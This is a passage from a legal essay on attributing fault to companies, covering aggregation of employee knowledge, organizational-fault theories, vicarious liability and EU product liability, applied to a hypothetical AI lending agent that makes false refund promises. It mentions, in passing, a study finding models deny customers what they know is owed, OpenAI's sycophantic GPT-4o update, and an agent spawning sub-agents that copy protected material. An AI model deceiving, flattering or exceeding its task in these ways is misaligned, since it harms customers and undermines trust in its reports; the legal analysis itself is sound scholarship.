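In March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer who should have made sure they were closed had gone to the bridge. The captain had no light to show whether the doors were shut, although captains had asked the company for one. Relatives of the dead wanted the inquest jury to consider whether the company had committed manslaughter. In *ex parte Spooner* (1987), Lord Justice Bingham was inclined to think that a company could commit that crime, but he rejected adding up different people's failures to prove it. He reasoned that evidence against one defendant cannot strengthen the case against another, and that a case against a company requires evidence that the company itself is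 guilty. Prosecutors charged the ferry company anyway. The case failed in 1990 because they could not prove manslaughter against anyone senior enough to count as the company.

A decade after the ferry disaster, a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The driver had missed the warning signals, and the device that should have alerted him was switched off. Prosecutors charged the operator, Great Western Trains, with manslaughter by gross negligence. Because that offense doesn't require proof of a particular state of mind, they hoped to prove it against the company directly. In *Attorney General's Reference (No 2 of 1999)*, the Court of Appeal held that they still had to identify an individual whose own gross negligence the law could attribute to the company.

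English and American courts differ on aggregation largely because they use different rules for attributing knowledge to a company. A US court can already attribute any employee's knowledge to the company, so combining what two employees knew is a small further step. Under the English identification doctrine, most employees' knowledge does not count as the company's, so combining it does not establish that the company knew anything.

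The English refusal to aggregate makes sense for intent but is harder to defend for negligence. Leaving a ship's door open is a minor slip, but it can lead to catastrophe if nobody checks the doors, so several ordinary lapses can together amount to gross carelessness by the company. Parliament accepted something like this in 2007, when it created an offense of corporate manslaughter based on how an organization manages its activities.

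### A view that most members reject

Nana (2009), in *Corporate Criminal Liability in the United Kingdom*, still considers a modified form of aggregation the least bad option for the UK. His argument uses the discursive dilemma, a puzzle about group decisions that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have analyzed.

Suppose three managers have to decide whether their company misled its customers. They agree that it did if its sales agent called a fee refundable and the fee was not refundable.

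| | Did the agent call the fee refundable? | Is the fee non-refundable? | Did the company mislead customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote only on the last question, the answer is no. If they vote on the first two and reason from the results, the answer is yes, although two of the three reject that answer. With three premises, each manager could reject a different one, and the committee would then reach a conclusion none of them believed.

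In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can at once accept every consistent combination of individual opinions, treat all members equally, decide every proposition by the same rule using only the members' opinions on that proposition, and always produce complete and consistent group opinions. To be consistent, a group must therefore give up one of the other conditions. Reasoning from premises, as the committee did, is one way to do that.

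The dilemma is a good answer to anyone who thinks a company's view is just shorthand for what most of its people think, but it gives much weaker support to aggregation. The three managers pooled their opinions and reached a conclusion the company could act on, whereas in the typical aggregation case nobody combined what the employees knew, and the court does so for the company years later. The dilemma is also about beliefs, so it doesn't show that a company can have a dishonest purpose that no employee had. Nana would look at how the company reacted when the dilemma arose. That seems sensible, since managers who accept both premises, see what follows and still vote no have done something blameworthy. But then the fault is in a decision they actually made, so the court hardly needs to combine what different employees knew.

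### Does information in the company's software count?

Knowledge about an automated system may be scattered among employees, as it was at the robotaxi company Cruise after a 2023 crash, or it may never reach an employee. A lender might have its fee terms in one database, its complaints in another and its agent's false promises in a third. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Diamantis argues that the law must sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and as intending what its automated systems decide. Otherwise companies could avoid liability by moving work from employees to algorithms.

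He adapts an idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In their example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes a museum's address in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believes the museum is at that address in the same sense as someone who remembers it, and that the notebook is therefore part of his mind.

The comparison fits some corporate software better than the rest. A fee table that an agent looks up in every conversation works much like the notebook, but thousands of transcripts that no person or program ever reads do not. A trained model is even harder to compare to the notebook. Otto's notebook gives the same address whatever he hopes to gain from it, while *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* found in its tests that a model may deny a customer something it can correctly identify as owed.

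Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest a less direct approach, in which a court would examine an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it, without treating the system as a legal person. The system's pursuit of goals would serve as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. The court would then draw a graph of causes to divide the blame among developers, deployers and users. In their opening example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user's request is too general to prove that the user intended any copying.

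The safety design looks like the most useful of these proxies, because somebody chose it. The pursuit of goals is weaker evidence. An agent that pushes loans hard shows that the lender wanted to sell loans, but not that anyone wanted to deceive borrowers.

In *Quoine v B2C2*, a civil case in Singapore, the court had to decide what a company with an automated trader knew, and it looked at what a human being knew. In April 2017 a fault cut the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine off from outside price data. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to quote an extreme price if market data ran short, and the software sold about 309 ether at around 10 bitcoin each, some 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price, but to succeed it had to show that B2C2 knew of the mistake. Nobody at B2C2 had been watching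 the trades.

In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake, so B2C2 won its contract claim. Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

The majority's rule suited software that did exactly what its programmer had written. But no programmer writes a language model's replies, and the people who trained the model often work for a different company from the one in court.

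### The verdict on the lending agent

Suppose the lender is in the United States and a court adds up what the lender's employees knew. The clerk knew from the 12 complaints that the agent had called the fee refundable. Whoever wrote the loan terms knew it wasn't, and the product manager knew that nothing checked the agent's messages anymore. The court would then treat the lender as knowing that its agent had made a false promise and could easily make it again.

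It is still not guilty of fraud, because fraud requires an intent to deceive and nobody at the lender had one.

Aggregation would matter more for an offense that required only knowledge. Under a law against knowingly letting an agent misstate a fee, the lender could be guilty, but only from when the complaints began. If the first complaint arrived after the agent had misled 300 customers, the offense would cover the other 100, who lost $50,000 of the $200,000. The offense would date back to the first conversation and cover nearly all 400 if a court also counted the agent's transcripts as the lender's knowledge.

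The developer's testers had seen the model invent terms to close sales, presumably before any customer lost money. Their knowledge would considerably strengthen the case against the lender, but a court cannot add it to what the lender's employees knew. The Bank of New England jury could count only what the bank's own employees knew within the scope of their employment, and the testers work for another company. The developer did not know about the fee, the complaints or the missing check, so neither company knew all the facts.

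If one company had both trained the model and run the agent, as xAI did with Grok, the testers' knowledge would be added to the clerk's. Because the lender bought the model from a supplier, the testers' knowledge does not count as the lender's. But the argument for aggregation was that a company should not escape liability by dividing up knowledge for its own benefit, and that argument is just as strong when two companies divide the work. It may also be hard to tell where one company's responsibility ends. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

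The result could be different if the developer had sent the lender's product manager a single email describing what its testers saw, because the lender would then have known about the risk before it removed the check.

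## Organizational fault: blaming the company's own systems and culture

Those who tried to justify adding up employees' knowledge often ended up judging how the company was run. The jury could convict the Bank of New England if the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties, and Elliott would ask whether a firm's controls could gather the information that the law required. The theory of organizational fault makes that kind of judgment central, holding that a company is at fault through its own policies, systems and culture, regardless of which individuals are to blame. Legislators in Australia and the UK have adopted several versions of the theory, but prosecutors have rarely used them against large companies.

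### Where to look for the fault

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that companies can have intentions of their own. In his account, every company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organization chart that shows who decides what and rules for recognizing when a decision is the company's. Suppose an oil company's executives vote to join a price-fixing cartel. Each may have private reasons for the vote, but if they follow the company's procedures and the decision fits its policy, French would say that the company itself intended to join. His account works well for decisions like this one, but less well for harm that nobody discussed at a meeting.

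In a 1972 case, a purchasing agent at a Hilton hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local convention association. His managers had told him not to do this, but the hotel company was still guilty of an antitrust crime. O'Sullivan's *An Analysis and Critique of the Failure to Prevent Model* uses the case to show how the law can blame an innocent organization for a rogue individual. To distinguish bad companies from good ones with a bad employee, the American law professor Pamela Bucy proposed in 1991 that prosecutors should have to prove that the company's "ethos" encouraged the crime. They could use evidence about its goals, training and monitoring, pay incentives and treatment of earlier offenses.

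Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite, two Australian scholars, put more weight on what the company does after the harm. Under their theory of reactive fault, once a court has established the harmful act, it can require the company to investigate, discipline those responsible and correct the cause. The company is at fault if it fails to respond properly. French made a similar argument in 1984 about an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight that had crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people. He thought that if a company learns how its practices contributed to a disaster and doesn't change them, it becomes responsible for the original disaster too. This approach suits failures that nobody foresaw, but a careless company could escape blame for harming its first victims by responding well.

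The most recent version is systems intentionality, developed by the Australian law professor Elise Bant. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) argues that a company's working procedures reveal its intentions, just as following a cake recipe shows that a cook intends to make a cake. The cook has that intention even if a food processor beats the eggs, or a helper carries out the steps while hoping the cake will fail. A company always intends to run its system, but whether it also intends a particular result depends on how the system is built.

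Bant also presumes that a company knows the features its system needs to work as designed, because otherwise the system would work only by coincidence. A company that attributes a result to a mistake therefore has to prove the mistake, which becomes harder if the system keeps producing the same result and nobody corrects it.

Two inquiries into the Australian casino company Crown show how much the choice of theory can matter. Crown's cashiers combined several deposits into a single database entry, so staff checking for money laundering could not see each one. O'Sullivan recounts that the first inquiry, led by Patricia Bergin, rejected the allegation that Crown had turned a blind eye, because its staff were looking and "just could not see". A later royal commission, led by Ray Finkelstein, looked at the system as a whole and found good reason to doubt that Crown had helped money launderers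 inadvertently. Finkelstein's reading is more convincing because outsiders had warned Crown several times that its practice could hide money laundering.

### Corporate culture in Australia's Criminal Code

Australia wrote the theory into Part 2.5 of its federal Criminal Code in 1995. If an offense requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, prosecutors must show that the company expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorized or permitted it. Section 12.3 lists four ways to do so:

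| What prosecutors can prove | Can the company answer that it used due diligence? |
|---|---|
| The board committed or permitted the offense | No |
| A high managerial agent committed or permitted it | Yes |
| A corporate culture directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach | No |
| The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance | No |

A high managerial agent is someone senior enough for their conduct to represent the company's policy. Corporate culture means an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company generally or in the part where the activity took place. A court may consider whether a high managerial agent had authorized similar offenses before, and whether the employee reasonably expected such an agent to approve this one. Prosecutors can therefore use a company's unwritten rules against it, even if its official rules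 are excellent.

Lawyers disagree about whether a company's culture can make it guilty when no individual is. The legal scholar Eric Colvin thinks it can. The Attorney-General's Department's guide to the section, *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, says it can't. In its example, a construction company neglects safety and a crane driver kills a rigger. The company could be guilty of manslaughter through negligence, but if a poor safety culture were enough to prove intent as well, nothing would separate manslaughter from murder. The guide therefore concludes that some employee or other human agent must have had the required state of mind, and that the culture only makes the company responsible for that person's fault, however junior the person is.

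The guide's argument makes sense for murder, but it would remove much of the theory's value for harms involving AI. If a model deceives customers and no employee intended, knew of or recklessly risked the deception, on the official reading the culture provisions have no fault to attribute to the company.

A separate rule for negligence, section 12.4, lets a court judge the company's conduct as a whole by combining what any number of employees did, even if none of them was individually negligent. Evidence of the company's negligence can include inadequate supervision or poor systems for getting information to the people who needed it. The English judges in the Southall train case refused to combine employees' conduct in this way.

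O'Sullivan reports that in about 25 years no court had applied the culture provisions in a case that went to trial and reached judgment. He blames the vagueness of "culture" and the difficulty of translating a bad culture into a specific state of mind. Parliament has also excluded the provisions from many federal statutes, although it recently extended them to the deliberate underpayment of wages. But prosecutors seldom charge companies under any theory. According to the law firm Holding Redlich (2020), the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) found that such prosecutions were rare and long, often ended without a conviction, and were commonly part of a strategy for prosecuting individuals. The ALRC's *Corporate Criminal Responsibility* (2020) recommended a single attribution rule for federal offenses and a new offense aimed at systematic misconduct.

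### Manslaughter and failure to prevent crime

The UK has applied the theory to particular crimes instead of writing it into a general code. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organization is guilty if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. A breach is gross if the organization's conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of it. The jury may consider whether attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices in the organization encouraged people to break safety law or tolerate violations of it.

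If the Act had existed when the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, prosecutors would not have had to prove manslaughter against a director. They could have used the captains' requests for a warning light as evidence about how the company managed safety. But they would still have had to show that the way senior management organized the company's activities was a substantial element in the breach.

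This condition is easier to satisfy in a small company, whose managers are close to the work. The first company convicted, in 2011, was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, which had about eight employees. It was fined £385,000 after a trench collapsed on one of its geologists. Over the Act's first ten years, prosecutors won roughly two dozen convictions, nearly all against small or medium-sized firms. The Act was meant to correct the identification doctrine's bias in favor of large companies, but it has so far done little to change who gets convicted.

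Prosecutors have used failure-to-prevent offenses against more large companies. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone associated with it, such as an employee or agent, pays a bribe to win it business or another advantage. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone in charge knew about the bribe. The company has a defense if it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

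Since September 2025 a similar offense has applied to fraud, with a defense for companies that had reasonable prevention procedures or could not reasonably have been expected to have any. It covers only large organizations, those that meet at least two of three criteria: more than £36 million in turnover, more than £18 million in assets and more than 250 employees. Australia introduced an offense of failing to prevent foreign bribery in September 2024 because the previous law had proved too hard to use, according to the legal directory Best Lawyers.

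O'Sullivan lists UK convictions for failing to prevent bribery against Sweett Group in 2016 and Skansen Interiors in 2018. Four other companies, including Rolls-Royce and Airbus, reached deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors suspend the charges if the company meets agreed conditions. A subsidiary of the commodities company Glencore pleaded guilty in 2022. Large companies have mostly settled or admitted guilt, so judges have had few chances to decide what counts as adequate procedures. Skansen, a refurbishment contractor with about 30 employees, did argue before a jury that its procedures were adequate, but it was convicted.

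Scholars disagree about whether "failing to prevent" accurately describes a company's part in an employee's crime. Horder thinks it does. O'Sullivan objects that it understates the guilt of a company whose systems produced the crime, and would use Bant's theory to distinguish careless companies from those that meant the crime to happen.

A more basic limit for AI is that the fraud offense applies only if an associated person has committed a fraud, and a model is not a person in law. If a model deceives customers and no human or company has committed fraud through it, the offense does not apply, no matter how bad the company's procedures were.

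### The college that removed its safeguards

The strongest judicial support for organizational fault came in a civil case, the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The company ran Captain Cook College, which sold online vocational courses. Under a government loan program, the college received a student's fees if the student was still enrolled on a set date. The student then owed the government the fees plus 20%, even if they had never studied.

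*The game is up for corporate fraudsters* (Bant, 2024) describes how a college's recruiters, working on commission, signed up students with pressure, misleading claims and "free" laptops. The college originally checked that recruits were suitable and understood the debt, and it withdrew students who never engaged with the course and could not be reached. About half of the students left before the fees were due. In September 2015 the college dropped both safeguards. Its monthly income from the program rose from A$326,125 in August to about A$18.9 million in December.

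Australia's consumer regulator accused the college of unconscionable conduct, a civil wrong that covers business behavior far outside acceptable standards. The college replied that it had never intended its recruiters to mislead anyone, but all seven judges found against it. The law firm Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* explains that the regulator did not need evidence that the decision makers wanted students to suffer.

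The college's reasons for the change still mattered. In the joint judgment excerpted in *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024), Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot endorsed the trial judge's reasoning that the college knew what the safeguards prevented and removed them to reverse a decline in market share. The trial judge said the situation would have been "quite different" if the college had been trying to protect students and had misjudged how. Blake Wills, the parent company's chief operating officer, was also liable. He knew the facts that made the conduct unconscionable, and it did not matter whether he considered it unconscionable.

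Two of the other judges went further. Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems, and cited Bant's work. Justice Edelman held that a company can have an intention through a system built with senior people's authority, even if automated processes carry it out. Eight years earlier, he had struggled to see how a company could act unconscionably when none of its people did. Bant finds his reference to senior authority too narrow, since a harmful practice can develop without formal approval.

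It is less clear how many judges support the theory. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporters of Gordon's reasoning, while Bant says only that this is arguable. Cheong also thinks English courts are moving in the same direction in negligence claims against parent companies. Bant says the decision extends to "virtually every aspect of corporate wrongdoing", including wrongdoing through AI. That seems too broad for a civil case about one statute. The college's managers also knew about the risk and chose to take it, so the court hardly needed a new theory to find against them.

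### What an AI company's system includes

To apply organizational fault to a developer, a court would have to decide what the relevant system was. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, is a useful example because OpenAI later described much of its process. No court has ruled on the update, and the description is OpenAI's own account.

| Part of the system | What a court could examine | The GPT-4o update |
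|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | Which behavior the company encouraged, and what it knew about the side effects | OpenAI added a reward for users' approval, which can favor agreeable replies |
| Release rules | Which findings could stop a launch | Blocking safety tests concentrated on malicious users; tests for deception mostly tracked progress |
| Test results | What staff knew before launch | Automated tests and a user trial looked good, but some expert testers felt uneasy |
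| Permissions | What the model could do without approval | Less important here, because the problem was what the model told users |
| Incident response | How quickly the company found and fixed the problem, and what it changed | OpenAI adjusted the system prompt on Sunday night, began a rollback on Monday and later tightened its release rules |

The release rules are the weakest point. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. When testers were uneasy but the numbers were favorable, the company followed the numbers. This looks more like negligence than an intention to flatter people. In French's terms, the company clearly decided to launch the update,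 but the resulting behavior went against its stated policy.

Fisse and Braithwaite would probably judge OpenAI more kindly because it withdrew the update within days, published an account of its mistakes and promised to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the metrics looked good. Whether that response was adequate depends on whether the new rules worked. OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face intrusion in 2026 is a harder test of its systems.

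Bant's theory is harder to apply. She includes automated tools in a company's system on the ground that code "has no autonomy in decision-making". That is reasonable for a program that carries out fixed steps, but a developer cannot work out a language model's future replies from its training process in the same way. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so it would be unfair to presume that OpenAI knew on launch day what the changes would do together. By that Sunday, however, it did know, and leaving the update running would have revealed much more about its intentions.

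Courts can avoid part of this difficulty by judging the procedures around the model, which people designed and can explain, instead of treating every reply as the company's plan. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) likewise argues that developers should be liable for public harm and systemic risks through both corporate-governance offenses and strict liability. Records of testing and release decisions would presumably be central evidence for such offenses.

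### Objections to blaming a system

Horder argues that a culture cannot be a crime. Fraud and bribery are acts that happen at a particular time and place, while a culture is a standing condition that may explain why an employee committed them. He still accepts good procedures as a defense, since they show that management had made crime harder to commit and less acceptable. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, rejected corporate culture as an attribution rule in 2022. O'Sullivan notes that the Commission was more favorable to Bant's theory but preferred failure-to-prevent offenses.

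Horder's point does not defeat every version of the theory. Under the Australian Code an employee still commits the act, and the culture matters only to the company's fault. In *Productivity Partners*, removing the safeguards was also an act, with a date and a reason. The objection is stronger when a company drifted into bad habits without any such act. A court may then be able to say that the company was badly run, but not whether it was negligent or reckless or intended the result. The official guide to the Australian Code acknowledges that the Code's idea of authorizing or permitting an offense doesn't distinguish between intention, knowledge and recklessness, which is a serious flaw in a rule for convicting people or companies of crimes of different gravity.

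Another worry is that one bad team may not represent the company. Under the Australian Code, a bad culture in just the part of the company where the offense took place can be enough, so a single sales office could in principle make a whole bank guilty. The legal scholar Celia Wells would allow a company the defense that the offense was against its established policy. Horder replies that someone must then decide how senior a person has to be to establish a policy, which leads back to identification. A better test may be whether the rest of the company could have noticed and corrected the team. The worry is also less serious for AI models than for sales offices, because a small team that configures a lender's agent decides how the company talks to every customer.

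Hindsight is a problem for any such test. After an accident, the missing safeguard seems obvious, and the two Crown inquiries show that careful people can draw different conclusions about the same system. The best protection is to judge the company on the information it had at the time. The college knew how many students its safeguards removed. OpenAI had its testers' comments before launch, but it also had favorable results that a reasonable company might have trusted. Bant's rule that the company must prove its mistake makes the hindsight problem worse, because a company may find it hard to prove that a risk that now looks obvious was not obvious before. In a criminal trial, that burden seems too heavy for a company that has run a system only once.

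The opposite danger is that companies will escape liability through paperwork. A failure-to-prevent defense rewards procedures, and a large company can easily produce a thick manual. But the company has to prove that the procedures were adequate or reasonable, and a manual that employees ignore is poor evidence of that. Bant would look at how the system works in practice, and under the Australian Code, courts consider what employees reasonably believed their managers would accept. For an AI company, a written policy of taking testers' concerns seriously would be weak evidence if testers had never delayed a launch. Courts would need the release records to find this out, so paper compliance is most likely to succeed when a case settles before anyone examines those records in public.

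### The verdict on the lending agent

Suppose the lender is in Australia and prosecutors charge it with a crime of dishonesty covered by the Code's culture provisions. They can point to the instruction to raise loan uptake, the missing check and the 12 complaints that apparently changed nothing. On the official reading, the lender is not guilty, because none of its employees was dishonest. On Colvin's reading, no employee has to have been dishonest, but an employee, agent or officer must still have committed the act for the Code to attribute it to the company. An AI agent is probably not an "agent" in that legal sense. In the UK, the lender would not be guilty of failing to prevent fraud either, since no person committed fraud.

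A crime of negligence would be easier to prove. If the law made it an offense for a lender to negligently let its agent misstate loan terms, an Australian court could look at the clerk's and the product manager's conduct together. Complaints that never reached the person responsible for the agent would be good evidence that the lender had poor systems for passing on information.

The lender is most at risk from a civil claim for unconscionable conduct, which Australian law also prohibits in financial services. Like Captain Cook College, it pushed for sales and removed a safeguard, and its customers lost money. But the college knew what its safeguards were preventing, and the example does not include the product manager's reason for removing the check. If the manager knew that the check was stopping false promises and removed it because the lender was losing too many loans, the lender would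 probably lose the case. If the check was rejecting accurate messages and the manager honestly thought the agent no longer needed it, the lender would have a much better defense.

Under Bant's approach, buying the model from another company would not protect the lender, because the lender chose to make the agent part of its own system. A court could presume that the lender knew the agent was built to raise loan uptake, but not that it knew the agent invented terms, because the system did not need false promises to work as designed. The lender would still have to prove that the promises were a mistake, which might be easy after the first few conversations but much harder after 12 complaints and 400 customers.

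A court could also judge the developer on its own system, without adding the lender's knowledge to the developer's. If the developer had no procedure for delaying a release because of its testers' findings, or for warning customers about them, its fault would go beyond an individual tester's silence, although that fault looks like negligence rather than fraud. A clear warning to the lender would be good evidence that the developer's system for warning customers worked.

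## Liability without proof of corporate fault

A court that judges a company by its systems and culture may have to reconstruct how the company trained, tested and released a model, and may still find only carelessness. Some lawyers think this is unnecessary for most harms. In their view, a company that profits from a system should pay for the harm it causes, whatever anyone at the company knew or intended.

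EU legislators already accept liability without proof of fault for defective products. The preamble to the European Union's 2024 directive on product liability calls it the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) makes a similar case for AI, arguing that companies seeking vast revenues from it should bear risks that society bears now. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, argues that victims can't prove negligence if only the company that built a model has the evidence about its design, training and safety.

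Scholars and legislators have tried to create liability without proof of corporate fault in two ways. The first treats the AI as an employee, so the company is liable for the AI's wrongs in civil and possibly criminal courts. The second treats the AI as a product, which leads only to civil compensation.

### The AI as an employee

US federal law has long made companies guilty of their employees' crimes. The leading case is *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Two of the railroad's traffic managers had given sugar refiners illegal rebates on its published freight rates. The railroad objected that a fine would punish innocent shareholders, but the Supreme Court upheld a fine of $108,000. The Court reasoned that companies handled most interstate trade, so the government would have no effective way to stop such rebates if companies could not commit crimes. Lower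 courts later applied the rule to federal crimes in general. Under this rule, a company is guilty if an employee of any rank commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

A company can't defend itself by showing that it took care, but prosecutors must still prove that an employee committed the crime, including its mental element. That requirement is the obstacle in cases involving AI. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* summarizes Diamantis's warning that as algorithms replace employees, companies will become harder to hold liable in both civil and criminal cases.

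Diamantis bases his solution on the reasons for holding companies liable for their employees. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), he argues that a company controls its employees' conduct, benefits from it and is best placed to correct it, and that the same is true of its algorithms. In *Employed Algorithms*, he builds on this argument by proposing that a company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over the algorithm and gets substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for any criminal or civil harm the algorithm causes, just as if a human employee had caused it.

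The definition fits a lender that writes its AI agent's instructions, sets the agent's permissions and profits from the loans. It may also fit the developer, which can retrain the model and earns money whenever the lender uses it. This overlap is not a serious defect, since human workers sometimes have two employers too.

It is harder to say when an algorithm has done something wrong than when a salesman has committed fraud by lying, because software has no legal duties to break and, in law, no dishonesty. Diamantis (2019) suggested that if a company uses algorithms in employees' roles, a court should treat the company as having the same mental state as one whose employees behaved in the same way.

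Inferring an AI model's intent from its behavior works best when the behavior is hard to explain innocently. If a trading program places and cancels thousands of orders in a pattern that only makes sense as market manipulation, a court can ask what it would infer about a human trader. The method works less well for a false statement, because a salesman who calls a fee refundable may be lying or may have misread the price list. A court would look at the salesman's emails and question him to find out which. It could test a model by asking it a neutral question first, as *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* did. If an agent answers correctly when it has nothing to sell and incorrectly when it does, its behavior is much closer to a lie than to a mistake.

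Negligence raises a similar problem. A court could ask whether a careful employee would have made the agent's mistake, but models fail differently from people. A model may draft a complicated contract well and then misread a date that any clerk would get right. Diamantis's *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) sets out criteria that any liability rule for AI should meet, including producing good outcomes, having a realistic chance of adoption and encouraging explainable software, and finds that most of the available options fail them.

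### England refuses vicarious liability for software

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on how English private law treats non-deliberate harm caused by AI. The taskforce is a group of lawyers and academics chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge. The statement is not binding, but Whittaker, a lawyer who advised on it, notes that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

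The taskforce rejected vicarious liability for an AI's acts. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) explain that an organization can be vicariously liable only for someone who could be liable themselves, and an AI tool cannot be liable because it has no legal personality. An employer may still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

An organization can be liable without being at fault if it owes a duty that it cannot pass on to anyone else, such as a hospital's duty to its patients. If an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool and a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, though it can seek a contribution from the developer. For the patient, the result is much the same as if a careless employee had caused the harm. These duties are rare and arise mainly in places like schools, prisons and care homes.

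Where no such duty or contract applies, the victim's main claim is negligence, and a loss that is nobody's fault normally stays with the victim. Slaughter and May report that the taskforce would look for careless decisions in design, testing and deployment, not carelessness in the output. A developer or deployer could be liable for harm an AI caused autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

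The taskforce's view is orthodox and probably right about current law, but it means Diamantis's worry is justified for civil claims in England.

### The AI as a product

When the law treats AI as a product, a court asks whether the product was defective and doesn't need to find a wrongdoer. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 law, applies to products marketed or first used after December 8, 2026. It covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

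Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior remains liable for harm that behavior causes. A developer therefore cannot excuse itself by showing that nobody ordered what the model did. Listing every conceivable side effect does not make a dangerous model legally safe either.

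The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Since most of the evidence is usually in the company's hands, several rules make this easier:

| The claimant's difficulty | What the court does |
|---|---|
| The company holds the evidence | Orders disclosure once the claim is plausible, and presumes a defect if the company does not comply |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, or broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Presumes a defect |
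| The product was defective, but the cause of the harm is unproven | Presumes the link if the harm is typical of that defect |
| The technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult | Presumes the defect, the link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. But a claimant who relies on an AI system's complexity does not have to explain how the system works, or how that makes the case hard to prove.

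The company's most important defense concerns the state of the art. It is not liable if it proves that, while it controlled the product, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew. Researchers have shown many times that language models invent facts and sometimes deceive people, so a developer could hardly call those tendencies undiscoverable. The defense might succeed for a kind of behavior that nobody had seen before. Member states may remove the defense for specific types of product if the public interest requires it.

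Companies also remain responsible for defects they introduce through later updates. Under the new rules, if an update like OpenAI's April 2025 release caused a user a recognized psychiatric illness, the company could not avoid liability by showing that the original model was safe.

The directive's biggest limit is the kind of harm it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical or medically recognized psychological injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent, and that the directive will not change this. For the UK, which has left the EU, the taskforce thought strict product liability would probably matter only for AI built into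 physical products such as household appliances.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that could have helped with some of the excluded harms. It would have kept the requirement of fault, but let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development too. That would fill a gap, because a manufacturer is not liable under the product directive if it never marketed the product or put it into service.

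Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. But the Act works mainly through regulators, who can inspect and fine companies. It gives an injured person no general right to compensation, so it cannot replace liability.

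### Product claims in the United States

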